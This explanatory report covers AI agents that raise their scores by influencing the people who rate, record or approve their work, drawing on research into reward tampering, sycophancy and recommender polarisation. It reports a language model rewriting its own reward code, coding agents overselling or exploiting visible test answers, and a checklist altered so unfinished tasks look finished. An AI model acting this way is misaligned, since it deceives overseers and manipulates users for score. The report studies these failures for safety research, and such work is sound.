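# How AI agents can corrupt their own evaluation by influencing people

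## What does it mean to tamper with an evaluation through people?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, such as showing a video, answering a question, or setting the temperature of a storeroom. Developers train agents, or choose between them, using a score, which is a number that should go up when the agent does better work. Calling a system an "agent" does not imply that it is conscious or has intentions.

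Every score involves a target and an evaluation signal, which are easy to confuse. The target is what the designers care about, such as people getting correct answers. The evaluation signal is what the designers can observe and compute the score from, such as ratings, clicks, logged measurements, or approvals. The two usually rise and fall together, which is why designers use the signal. But people supply many of these signals, and an agent that deals with people can affect what they report. An agent tampers with its evaluation through people when it raises its score by getting them to change the signal without a matching gain in the target.

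The problem is most pressing in reinforcement learning. The agent acts, and a program computes a score (the reward) and adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring actions more likely. People are too slow to score every action, so developers usually have them judge a sample, then use those judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would score an output. The agent then trains on these predictions, and the whole process is called training from human feedback. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which an evaluator watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot and chose, about 900 times, the clip that looked more like a backflip. The evaluator spent less than an hour judging while the robot practiced for about 70 hours, so any mistake in the judgments had plenty of time to shape what the robot learned.

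A reward model's score is a stand-in for what users find satisfying. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that when training optimizes this score too heavily, the score keeps rising but becomes a worse measure of user satisfaction. Some of the book's examples have purely technical causes, such as models that repeat rare scraps of text because of a numerical quirk in the reward model. Others plausibly involve human weakness, such as long, confident answers that score well but help no more than short ones.

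### An invented warehouse

Suppose an agent runs a food warehouse, and its managers score it on how many crates the staff log as spoiled, with fewer being better. In this invented example, 80 of 1,000 crates spoil, and at first the staff log all 80.

| What the agent does | Crates that spoil | Crates in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 80 | 80 |
| Improves the cooling | 60 | 60 |
| Edits the database | 80 | whatever figure it enters |
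| Persuades staff that borderline crates need no entry | 80 | 30 |

Better cooling saves 20 crates and lowers the logged spoilage by 20, while persuasion lowers it by 50 without saving any. Anyone who trains or selects agents on the log alone will therefore favour the agent that persuades people over the one that fixed the cooling, and will believe that spoilage has fallen by more than half.

Editing the database is direct tampering because the agent alters the sensor, file or program that produces the score, with no person in between. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a language model that did this. After training on milder ways of cheating, the model was given access to a version of its own reward code and rewrote it to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without that training made no attempt in 100,000 trials. The setup was artificial and the rate was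 tiny, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists several newer cases in which agents exploited the tests meant to check their work.

Anthropic compares direct tampering to an employee who hacks the payroll system and adds a zero to their salary. Persuading the warehouse staff is more like convincing the payroll clerk that the overtime rules have changed. The clerk uses her own password to enter the new figure and may believe it is right. File permissions and access logs don't help, because nobody gained unauthorized access.

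Researchers draw the boundaries in different places. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats both routes as one problem, and lists hardware failure and manipulation of the supervisor as reasons why the feedback an agent receives may differ from the true feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function. It excludes "gaming", where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward process without changing the process. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses "feedback gaming" for chatbots that win good ratings by manipulating users, because "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person, but it grants that its examples fit either description mathematically.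 "Tampering through people" covers both, because the evaluation is wrong whether the influence lasts, as it may have with the warehouse staff, or soon fades, as it may with a flattered rater.

### Four roles a person can have

People contribute to an agent's score in different roles, and their role affects how the agent could mislead them. This report uses its own division into four roles.

A rater judges what the agent did, and the judgement either is the score or trains the reward model. Raters can misjudge what they see. In OpenAI's early work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved this behaviour until the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

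Other people never give a verdict, but a platform counts what they do, such as how long they watch, and treats the count as a sign that its service is good. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a recommender could benefit from nudging someone into a long video series. The person keeps watching without much interest because they have already spent several hours on it, and the extra watch time still counts.

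The warehouse staff are recorders. They write down a measurement of something outside themselves, and their opinion of the agent should not affect it. Finally, a gatekeeper approves or blocks work, and the approvals feed the score. Wearing a gatekeeper down may be enough to corrupt the score, even without deception. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a tired overseer may approve quickly and accept any rationale that reads fluently, and that training on such approvals can reinforce the conditions that weakened the overseer's judgement.

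The person who rates an agent can also be the person whose habits it changes. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore to satisfy, so the user gives the assistant higher ratings.

The roles differ most in what an independent check would look like. For a recorder, the check is easy to describe, because a second inspector can count the crates. A second rater can check the first, but may share the same blind spots. For users whose behaviour the platform counts, a check would require knowing what they would have watched without the recommender, and as Carroll and colleagues note, people's preferences change anyway, often for the better.

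### A three-part test

An agent's behaviour is tampering through people if it meets three conditions:

1. A person's act changes the evaluation signal.
2. The target does not improve to match.
3. The behaviour persists because it raises the score.

Later sections grade their evidence by these conditions, so it is worth trying them on some cases first.

The warehouse agent could use honest persuasion, showing the staff that they leave the cold-room door open too long. If they then change their habits, actual and logged spoilage might both fall to 60. The staff's actions changed the signal, and the agent may well keep giving such advice because it is rewarded for it, but this is not tampering because the target improved to match. Many useful systems work by influencing people. Carroll and colleagues mention software that picks the order of maths exercises, which would be worthless if it did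 not change what students believe.

Suppose instead that the staff had been logging 100 spoiled crates when only 80 had spoiled, and the agent points out the mistake. The log drops by 20 without a single crate being saved, so the second condition, taken literally, is met. It shouldn't be, because the correction brings the signal closer to the target. The condition should therefore compare the new log with an accurate count rather than with the previous log.

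An agent can tamper with its evaluation even if each of its statements is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by talking about recent crashes, all of them real. A warehouse agent could likewise tell the staff accurately how many borderline crates turn out fine, and leave them with a false rule.

Flattery is harder to classify. A user shows a chatbot a weak poem, the chatbot praises it, and the user gives a good rating. If the target was useful criticism, the first two conditions hold. Whether the third holds depends on how the chatbot came to flatter users, and recent measurements have made that question harder to answer.

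A false progress report is a similar case. A coding agent reports that a job is finished when it is not, and the supervisor approves the work. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found high rates of "overselling", meaning lying about task success. The first two conditions hold whenever the supervisor's approval counts towards a score and the false report wins that approval. The sessions cannot establish the third, because a transcript does not show what kind of training produced the behaviour.

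Influence can also run the other way, from the person to the agent. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had simulated users press coding agents, round after round, to raise a score on test data whose correct answers were in the agents' workspace. In a small first experiment, both agents exploited those answers in all ten runs. The public score reached 100% every time, while accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%. On a larger set of 34 tasks, the researchers judged 403 of 1,326 runs exploitative, and stronger pressure moved the average first exploit from round 20 to round 4. The gap between signal and target is clear, but the first condition fails because the agent's code, not a person's act, changed the score, mostly by copying the answers or training on them. If the user then approved the work because of the 100% score, and the approval fed a further score, the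 user would have become a misled gatekeeper, and the case would start to look like the false progress report.

### Why the third condition is hard to show

An investigator can check the first two conditions by watching the staff and recounting the crates. The third concerns history. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) explains what this type of claim requires in sociology, and the same requirement applies here. Anyone who claims that a thing is there because of what it does must identify a process of selection or reinforcement through which the effect kept the thing in place. The paper gives the example of a knife repurposed to tighten loose screws. The knife does the job, but tightening screws is not part of why knives exist.

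Flattery may win good ratings without having been learned from them. The most obvious other source is the human writing that language models learn to imitate, which Carroll and colleagues call the simplest way for manipulation to arise in these models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models at each stage of training for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Before any training on preferences, when the models had learned only from raw text and then from curated example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy that they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

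Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages. Every model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt even before fine-tuning. Caving in, or dropping a correct answer because the user objects, was largely absent before fine-tuning but present in every fine-tuned version. So the third condition might hold for caving in but not for deference. The finding doesn't prove that it holds even for caving in, because some of the fine-tuned versions had only been trained to imitate example answers, not on anyone's preferences. Ratings could still have shaped those examples if developers generated them with an older model trained on ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational, and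 says this evidence does not cleanly separate the possible causes.

Changing what the agent is rewarded for would provide better evidence. Managers could start scoring the warehouse agent on a count by outside inspectors and retrain it. If it then stopped talking about borderline crates, while an otherwise identical agent still scored on the staff's log continued, scoring on the log had very probably sustained the behavior. This test can still miss tampering that develops because a different behavior was rewarded. In Anthropic's experiment, models that had learned to be sycophantic went on to alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished, before any training on that task.

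Tampering through people does not require intent. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they find no agreed way to measure this. The robot hand did not need any concept of an evaluator or of deception. Positions that blocked the evaluator's view earned approval, so training made them more common. Everitt and colleagues apply the philosopher Daniel Dennett's line "competence often precedes comprehension" to this kind of behaviour.

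Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent could include accidents. A system trying actions at random might do something covert and harmful once. The third condition excludes such accidents because they don't persist, so a single transcript, however damning, is not enough to show that the condition is met. If an agent wrote out a plan to mislead its reviewer to get an approval, that would be good evidence of intent and some evidence that the approval drives the behaviour. The case would be much stronger if the agent dropped the tactic once approvals stopped counting.

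## Why would an agent trained on a score learn to influence people?

An agent that talks to the people who score it can change what they later report, and so change its own reward. The textbook model of reinforcement learning leaves out this possibility. It assumes that the agent receives the reward the designers meant to give, whatever it does. That assumption fits a chess program fairly well, since no move can change the rules for who wins.

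### Feedback that the agent can change

Kumar and colleagues drop the textbook assumption in what they call a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. The corrupt-feedback version adds some steps between what the agent does and what it learns from:

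1. The agent acts, and sends the feedback provider a query, such as "how good was that action?"
2. The provider produces the true feedback, which depends on the query and on the state of the world when the agent acted.
3. A corruption function turns the true feedback into the observed feedback, and the agent learns from that.

The observed feedback is c(new state, query, true feedback), where c is the corruption function. The designers judge the agent by a separate reward function, whose output the agent never sees.

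The person giving the feedback is part of the "new state", so an agent that changes the person also changes what c does to the true feedback. For the personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward as the user's immediate satisfaction according to the idealised preferences they had before any manipulation. Corruption is the gap between those preferences and what the user reports, and the report depends on the user's state of mind and what they have been told. In the invented warehouse example, the true feedback is 80 spoiled crates and the observed feedback is 30.

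Corruption of a reward can be temporary or lasting. The REALab simulation stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Pushing one block spoils only the current reading, much like briefly flattering a rater. Pushing the other also shifts every later reading, much like changing a user's tastes.

Whether a score stays reliable also depends on the signal it is based on. Kumar and colleagues imagine an agent whose supervisor gets inaccurate news. The news makes the supervisor's approval unreliable, but a score based on their bank balance would still be reliable.

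The weak point of this model is the phrase "before any manipulation". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant can't satisfy both the earlier and the later Alice, and always siding with the earlier one can do harm. A therapy chatbot that serves a client's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every version of the person's preferences. The warehouse example avoids this problem because whether a crate is spoiled doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. For a recommender or a companion chatbot, somebody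 has to decide which preferences define the target before anyone can judge whether the agent missed it.

### Following the arrows

A causal influence diagram shows how an agent's action could affect its reward. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing can affect another, and an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. One thing can predict another without affecting it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a slippery pavement is evidence of rain, but making the pavement slippery doesn't cause rain.

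*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if choosing its effect on X, separately from all its other effects, would matter to its reward. More exactly, let U be the agent's total reward, and let U(X_d) be the total reward if X took the value that decision d would give it while everything else stayed the same. The incentive exists if, for some d, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U under every optimal policy. The paper also proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to a reward.

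Applying the test to a recommender takes some care over what goes in the diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students who each click on the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics, while the other clicks because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender's records of the two are identical, yet the first is likelier to click on a later article about federal politics. A diagram that contains only the records would therefore leave out something that affects the clicks, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add the user's hidden preferences. Two chains then lead to the reward:

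- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → user's preferences → later click → reward

The designers want the agent to use the first chain by finding things the user already likes. The second chain passes through the user's preferences, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on them. A click from either chain adds the same amount to the score.

By the same test, a recommender has no incentive to influence the opinions a user held before it started, because its decisions can't change them. It also has no incentive to influence opinions that never affect clicks, even if its recommendations shift them as a side effect.

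A chain of arrows in the diagram means only that one thing can affect another. As Everitt and colleagues point out in their work on reward tampering, a diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper but can't establish one. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and anyone who leaves out a real arrow will wrongly conclude that the agent has no incentive to tamper.

### Is the user a judge or part of the environment?

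Researchers classify this kind of influence in different ways. Everitt and colleagues call an agent's influence on its trainers "feedback tampering" and treat it as a way of tampering with the reward function. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms sway users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they count it as a present-day case of tampering with the reward process.

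Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a recommender's reward function is usually a fixed formula, such as one point per click, which influencing users does not change. In their view, the user is part of the environment, so influencing the user changes the transition function, the rule for how the environment responds to the next recommendation. This makes it transition tampering.

The label matters because remedies for one problem may not work for the other. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three known remedies for reward-function tampering fail for recommenders. All three assume that the hidden thing the agent is supposed to serve does not directly affect what happens next. A recommender is supposed to serve the user's preferences, which do affect the next click, and the system must record that click to learn. A fourth remedy would reward the agent for the clicks that a model of the user's preferences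 predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. This could work for recommenders in principle, but the model would have to update when a user became interested in politics independently and not when the feed caused the interest.

Both labels seem right, but for different systems. Users can alter the reward function if a company trains a reward model on their ratings, but not if a platform counts clicks. One product could have both problems if a rating scores today's reply and also helps train next month's reward model. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their classification depends on which part of the world one treats as the reward function. Kumar and colleagues see no difference between tampering with the function and corrupting its output at every step, if the agent observes the same feedback.

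### When influence pays

Whether the later gain from influencing people outweighs the initial loss depends on how far into the future the agent's training counts rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a strongly left-wing user who at first clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on right-wing posts with probability 0.1. Seeing right-wing posts gradually makes this user more partisan, and the probability of clicking on a left-wing post can rise to 0.75. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose a single right-wing post has the whole effect.

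Option A shows a left-wing post at every step and earns 0.4 each time. Option B shows one right-wing post, which earns 0.1, and then left-wing posts that earn 0.75 each. B earns 0.3 less than A at the first step but 0.35 more at every later step.

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With one later step, B has the higher discounted total if 0.35γ > 0.3, which requires γ above about 0.86. With two later steps, the condition is 0.35(γ + γ²) > 0.3, which requires γ above only about 0.55.

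| Later steps that count | B wins if the discount factor exceeds about |
|---|---|
| 0 | never wins |
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| no limit | 0.46 |

The user and the reward are the same in every row. Lengthening the horizon (the number of steps that count) is enough to make B earn more expected clicks than A instead of fewer. Over 30 steps without discounting, A earns 12 expected clicks and B almost 22. Even if it took five right-wing posts to polarise the user, B would be ahead after ten steps. In the full simulation, where the effect builds up gradually, a standard learning algorithm learned to polarise most of the users.

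The same numbers show why an agent with an instrumental control incentive may not act on it. With one later step and a discount factor of 0.5, A earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and B earns 0.1 + 0.375 = 0.475, so the best policy leaves the user alone. But if the agent could show the left-wing post and still have the user's preferences change as B would have changed them, it would earn 0.4 + 0.375 = 0.775. Because 0.775 differs from 0.6, the incentive exists even though acting on it by choosing B would reduce the total reward. In a related distinction, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties an agent's intention to the reasons it chose its policy, whereas the incentive concerns only whether control over the variable would affect the reward.

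Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of the horizon result for a simple class of cases, in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influence is optimal once the horizon is long enough. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but this turns him into a believer and each later one earns 100, so influencing him is worthwhile if the horizon is at least three steps.

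Some developers are now working towards longer horizons. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that simulates users. Its tests include ten-turn loops, in which a recommender repeatedly picks items for a simulated person, to find out whether the simulator could support long-horizon training. A recommender trained this way could learn to influence people only to the extent that the simulated users' preferences can change.

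### Why a short horizon is no guarantee

The obvious response is to count only the immediate reward, in which case B never wins in the example above. Some researchers have recommended this. Others have pointed to agents that manipulate people even with a horizon of one step, and still others have argued for longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues explain how all of them can be right.

A shorter horizon removes some kinds of influence. If changing a person's mind takes ten steps, an agent whose training episodes last five can't do it. Even when the agent has time to influence someone, the episode may end before the gain makes up for the reward it gave up to do so. But an agent with a short horizon also ignores the harm its influence does later. Clickbait gets clicks now but erodes users' trust in the platform over time, so an agent that counts only the next click will always choose it, while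 one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

Even an agent that seeks only short-term feedback can learn to influence people, if the influence takes effect before they give that feedback. The warehouse agent can explain its false rule in the morning and benefit from that evening's log, so scoring it one day at a time would not help. Kumar and colleagues describe a REALab agent that chose each action only for its immediate feedback, which reduced tampering but did not end it. The agent collected apples as its designers intended, but when an apple lay beside the blocks that stored its feedback, it picked up a block and carried it around because that raised the reading at once. An ordinary reinforcement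 learning agent, which looked ahead, ignored the apples and went straight for the blocks.

A chatbot's answer also persuades the rater before they rate it. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), current reinforcement learning for language models accounts only for people's immediate preferences. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for well-being, argues that such signals reinforce whatever feels most supportive in the moment, often agreement and validation, even when this makes longer-term outcomes worse. The mechanism requires only a rater who likes agreement and a score that includes the rating, though neither passage reports an experiment.

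The way developers train and choose systems can also reward long-run effects. Suppose a company trains two recommenders purely on the next click, and one of them, by accident, shows a few more polarising posts. After a month the company keeps whichever has more clicks. That choice rewards a month of influence, even though both recommenders were trained only on the next click. Repeated retraining could have a similar effect. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method that trains language models directly on users' conversations and long-term histories, with the aim of continual personalisation. If a developer applied it round after round to a model's own users, the replies in one round could shape the feedback in the next. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about training on stored data. An agent can't influence records that people made before it acted, but they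 expect realistic systems to alternate between collecting data and learning from it.

### Experiments on selection

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection can have this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. A news recommender can cause it by changing what its readers like, or by driving some of them away so that the rest are easier to predict. Such a shift may be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and fewer collisions then appear in its inputs.

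Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. A developer may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, then reveal it with a change that looks harmless.

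The change under study was population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the program replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth at regular intervals. The first experiments used two deliberately tiny tasks.

The first was a prediction problem. The learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary learners almost never sacrificed accuracy now for an easier task later, but learners trained with selection and large populations often did.

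The second was a prisoner's dilemma that each agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point at the next step. The agents' training counted only the current reward, so they should always have defected, and ordinary agents nearly always did. Cooperation is the failure here because the agent gives up reward now to improve its own future circumstances, as a recommender does when it gives up immediate reward to change a user. Agents under selection often cooperated, especially in larger populations and when selection was more frequent.

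This happened even when selection took place after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, and is therefore collecting the benefit when the program compares scores. To check, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no selection and no weight on the future. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time. These runs had a contrived start, in which the researchers planted one artificial memory and fixed the opening state. Without a start of that kind, the agent always learned to defect.

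The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, both with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps, using the same random seeds for both versions.

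Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. Often a single type of reader dominated the site after a few hundred steps. Since more accurate recommenders might cause more change even without selection, the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy but less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could take advantage of the chance to influence readers.

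The researchers wrote the shift into this simulation, so it can't show that real readers change this way. The pattern also held only when readers started out roughly evenly spread across types and the mix of readers could change faster than their interests. The experiments do show that developers can change how much a system influences its users without changing the reward or any learner's horizon. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions, greatly reduced the problem in the two tiny tasks but did little in the news simulation.

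### From incentive to learned behaviour

Training may never teach an agent to influence people, even when doing so would raise its score. The agent must first be able to affect the person. Kumar and colleagues observe that this is easier when the task involves the people who give the feedback. A robot that stacks boxes has few chances to influence its supervisor, but an assistant that talks to its user all day must learn to predict how the user will react, and it can use that knowledge to manipulate the user as well as to help.

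Influencing people must also raise the agent's net score more than the alternatives would. If honest work already gets nearly the maximum score, influence can add little. A large and lasting effect benefits the agent more than a brief one, though Kumar and colleagues add that designers may find large effects easier to block in advance.

The agent must then try the behaviour at least once, since training can only reinforce what the agent does. In several REALab experiments, the agents never discovered tampering because the blocks were too far from the apples, and the researchers had to move them closer. A language model may be more likely to try influencing people, because its training data includes many examples of flattery and persuasion. Agents that choose among large actions are also more likely to try it, because one instruction such as "email the supervisor" can set off a sequence of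 smaller steps.

Finally, training must involve enough optimisation to distinguish the benefit of influence from noise. Suppose that influence raises the chance of a click from 0.40 to 0.75. By ordinary statistical standards, about 30 recommendations with influence and 30 without would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 0.40 to 0.41 would take nearly 40,000 of each. A small research project might never detect such a small advantage, but a large platform could collect that much data quickly.

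Kasirzadeh and Evans define the incentive to tamper with users separately from the behaviour. User tampering is learnable if changing the user's preferences would raise the recommender's expected reward. A recommender exploits it only if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Researchers can create that world in a simulation by removing the effect of recommendations on preferences and training again. They can't remove that effect for real users on a live platform, so there they have to look for less direct evidence.

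## Do recommender systems change their users to raise their own scores?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that social media feeds already change their users to get more clicks. He thinks this can get more clicks than just showing people things that interest them. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he described the method as sending people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", who will click more readily on whatever comes next. Each nudge is small, but a heavy user gets hundreds a day. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell says changing people helps because a feed earns more from users whose clicks it can predict, and he believes that people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

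Russell hedged the claim in the interview. He said the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He also said that nobody outside the companies knows what happens on real platforms, because the companies don't share the data.

Confirming the claim would take evidence that recommendations change what users want, that the changed users click more, and that training favoured those recommendations for that reason. The last part is the hardest to show because most of what people observe has a simpler explanation. Extreme posts may get clicks immediately, in which case a system would learn to show them even if they never changed anyone, and any change in users would be a side effect. A feed full of extreme posts, read by people who are growing more extreme, fits both explanations. Even if changing users increases clicks, the gain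 may be too small for a learning algorithm to detect amid the noise.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the source of the left-wing user in the horizon calculation above, is the clearest demonstration that an algorithm can learn this strategy. In each episode, the agent recommends 30 posts to one user, one at a time. It chooses each post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source and earns one point if the user clicks. The agent observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked, not the user's preferences.

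There are five users, and each starts with a fixed chance of clicking on a post from each source:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a polarisation rule to the simulation. Whenever a left-wing user is shown a right-wing post, the program multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than one, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Right-wing users shown left-wing posts become more likely to click on right-wing posts in the same way, and the centrist is unaffected. The rule is loosely based on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on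 social media can make people more polarised. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their version greatly simplified.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the agent with Q-learning, the method Krueger and colleagues used in their prisoner's dilemma, and gave later clicks almost the same weight as immediate ones. They chose the plain version of Q-learning, rather than the neural-network version most industrial systems use, because it provably finds the best policy given enough training. Poor learning therefore could not explain a failure to tamper. After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user.

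With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of an episode identifying the type of user, mostly by showing centrist and left-wing posts and counting the clicks. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. It spent the second half showing left-wing posts, which the users had become much more likely to click. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The same three phases appeared with four users the agent had not encountered in training.

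The agent mostly showed the centrist user what that user had liked from the start. The polarisation rule gave it no way to change a centrist, so this is good evidence that it treated the other users differently because it could change them. By the second quarter, the agent had little left to learn about a strongly left-wing user, who clicked on only one right-wing post in ten. Without the polarisation rule, showing this user a long run of right-wing posts would only have lost clicks. This simulation therefore meets the third condition for tampering, that the behaviour persists because it raises the score.

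Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the agent with a crude recommender that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The crude recommender earned a similar total. They conclude that policies without deliberate tampering can do about as well, yet training produced the tampering policy every time they repeated it. Ten random picks include on average more than three posts from the opposing side, so the crude recommender also polarises its users a little by accident and then gets the extra clicks. The comparison therefore can't show how much a recommender would lose by leaving users as they were.

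The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover, from clicks alone, that giving up clicks now to change a user can bring more clicks later. It doesn't show how often real users can be changed this way, because the agent found a rule that Kasirzadeh and Evans had built into the simulation.

### Forecasting the change before launch

To avoid this, a company would need to know before launching a recommender how it would change people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2022) proposed a way to estimate that from records the company already has.

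The method trains a neural network on past sessions, which record the items people saw and what they chose. The network estimates each person's current preferences to predict their next choice. Analysts can then use it to simulate how people would respond to a recommender before it is launched. In the simulation, the network repeatedly picks a likely choice and adds it to the person's history. This forecasts how their preferences would change.

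Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the forecasts on simulated users. Each user's preference is a direction, measured in degrees, and an item engages the user more when it points the same way. All the users start near 130°, and their preferences drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, following a model from economics. In two regions, around 80° and 270°, users choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. Russell's idea that predictable users are worth more is therefore built into the simulation, much as polarisation was built into the news simulation.

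Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that maximised only immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole session. The reinforcement learning recommender moved users' preferences far from where they began and clustered them in one region of preference space. The other recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but much less.

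They also needed a way to say which changes are bad, since not every change is. Carroll and colleagues asked how well the chosen items would have suited two other versions of the same user: the user as they were at the start, and the user as they would have become with a feed of random items. A penalised recommender was then trained to do well by all three standards. These are the results, where higher is better:

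| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scored highest on engagement, the only one of the three standards most platforms would measure, and worst on the other two. The penalty fixed the two poor results but cut engagement by about 30%, to a little below that of the system that ignored the future altogether. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it.

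Those figures come from recommenders trained and judged with full knowledge of the simulated users, which no company has about its real users. When Carroll and colleagues used the neural network's estimates instead, the recommenders still ranked in the right order, and a penalised recommender trained entirely on forecasts did almost as well when tested on the simulated users themselves. But the estimates made the harmful system look better than it was. Judged by random-feed preferences, the long-run recommender had an estimated score of 2.05 and a true score of −1.09. The method looks useful for choosing between two recommenders, but risky for judging whether either one is safe.

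The random feed is a debatable standard too. Carroll and colleagues call the change it produces "natural", but their users also drifted under it, towards the opposite region from the one the trained recommenders favoured. They also had to assume that they knew how preferences turn into choices. They acknowledge that they picked a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

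### What happens when researchers change a real feed

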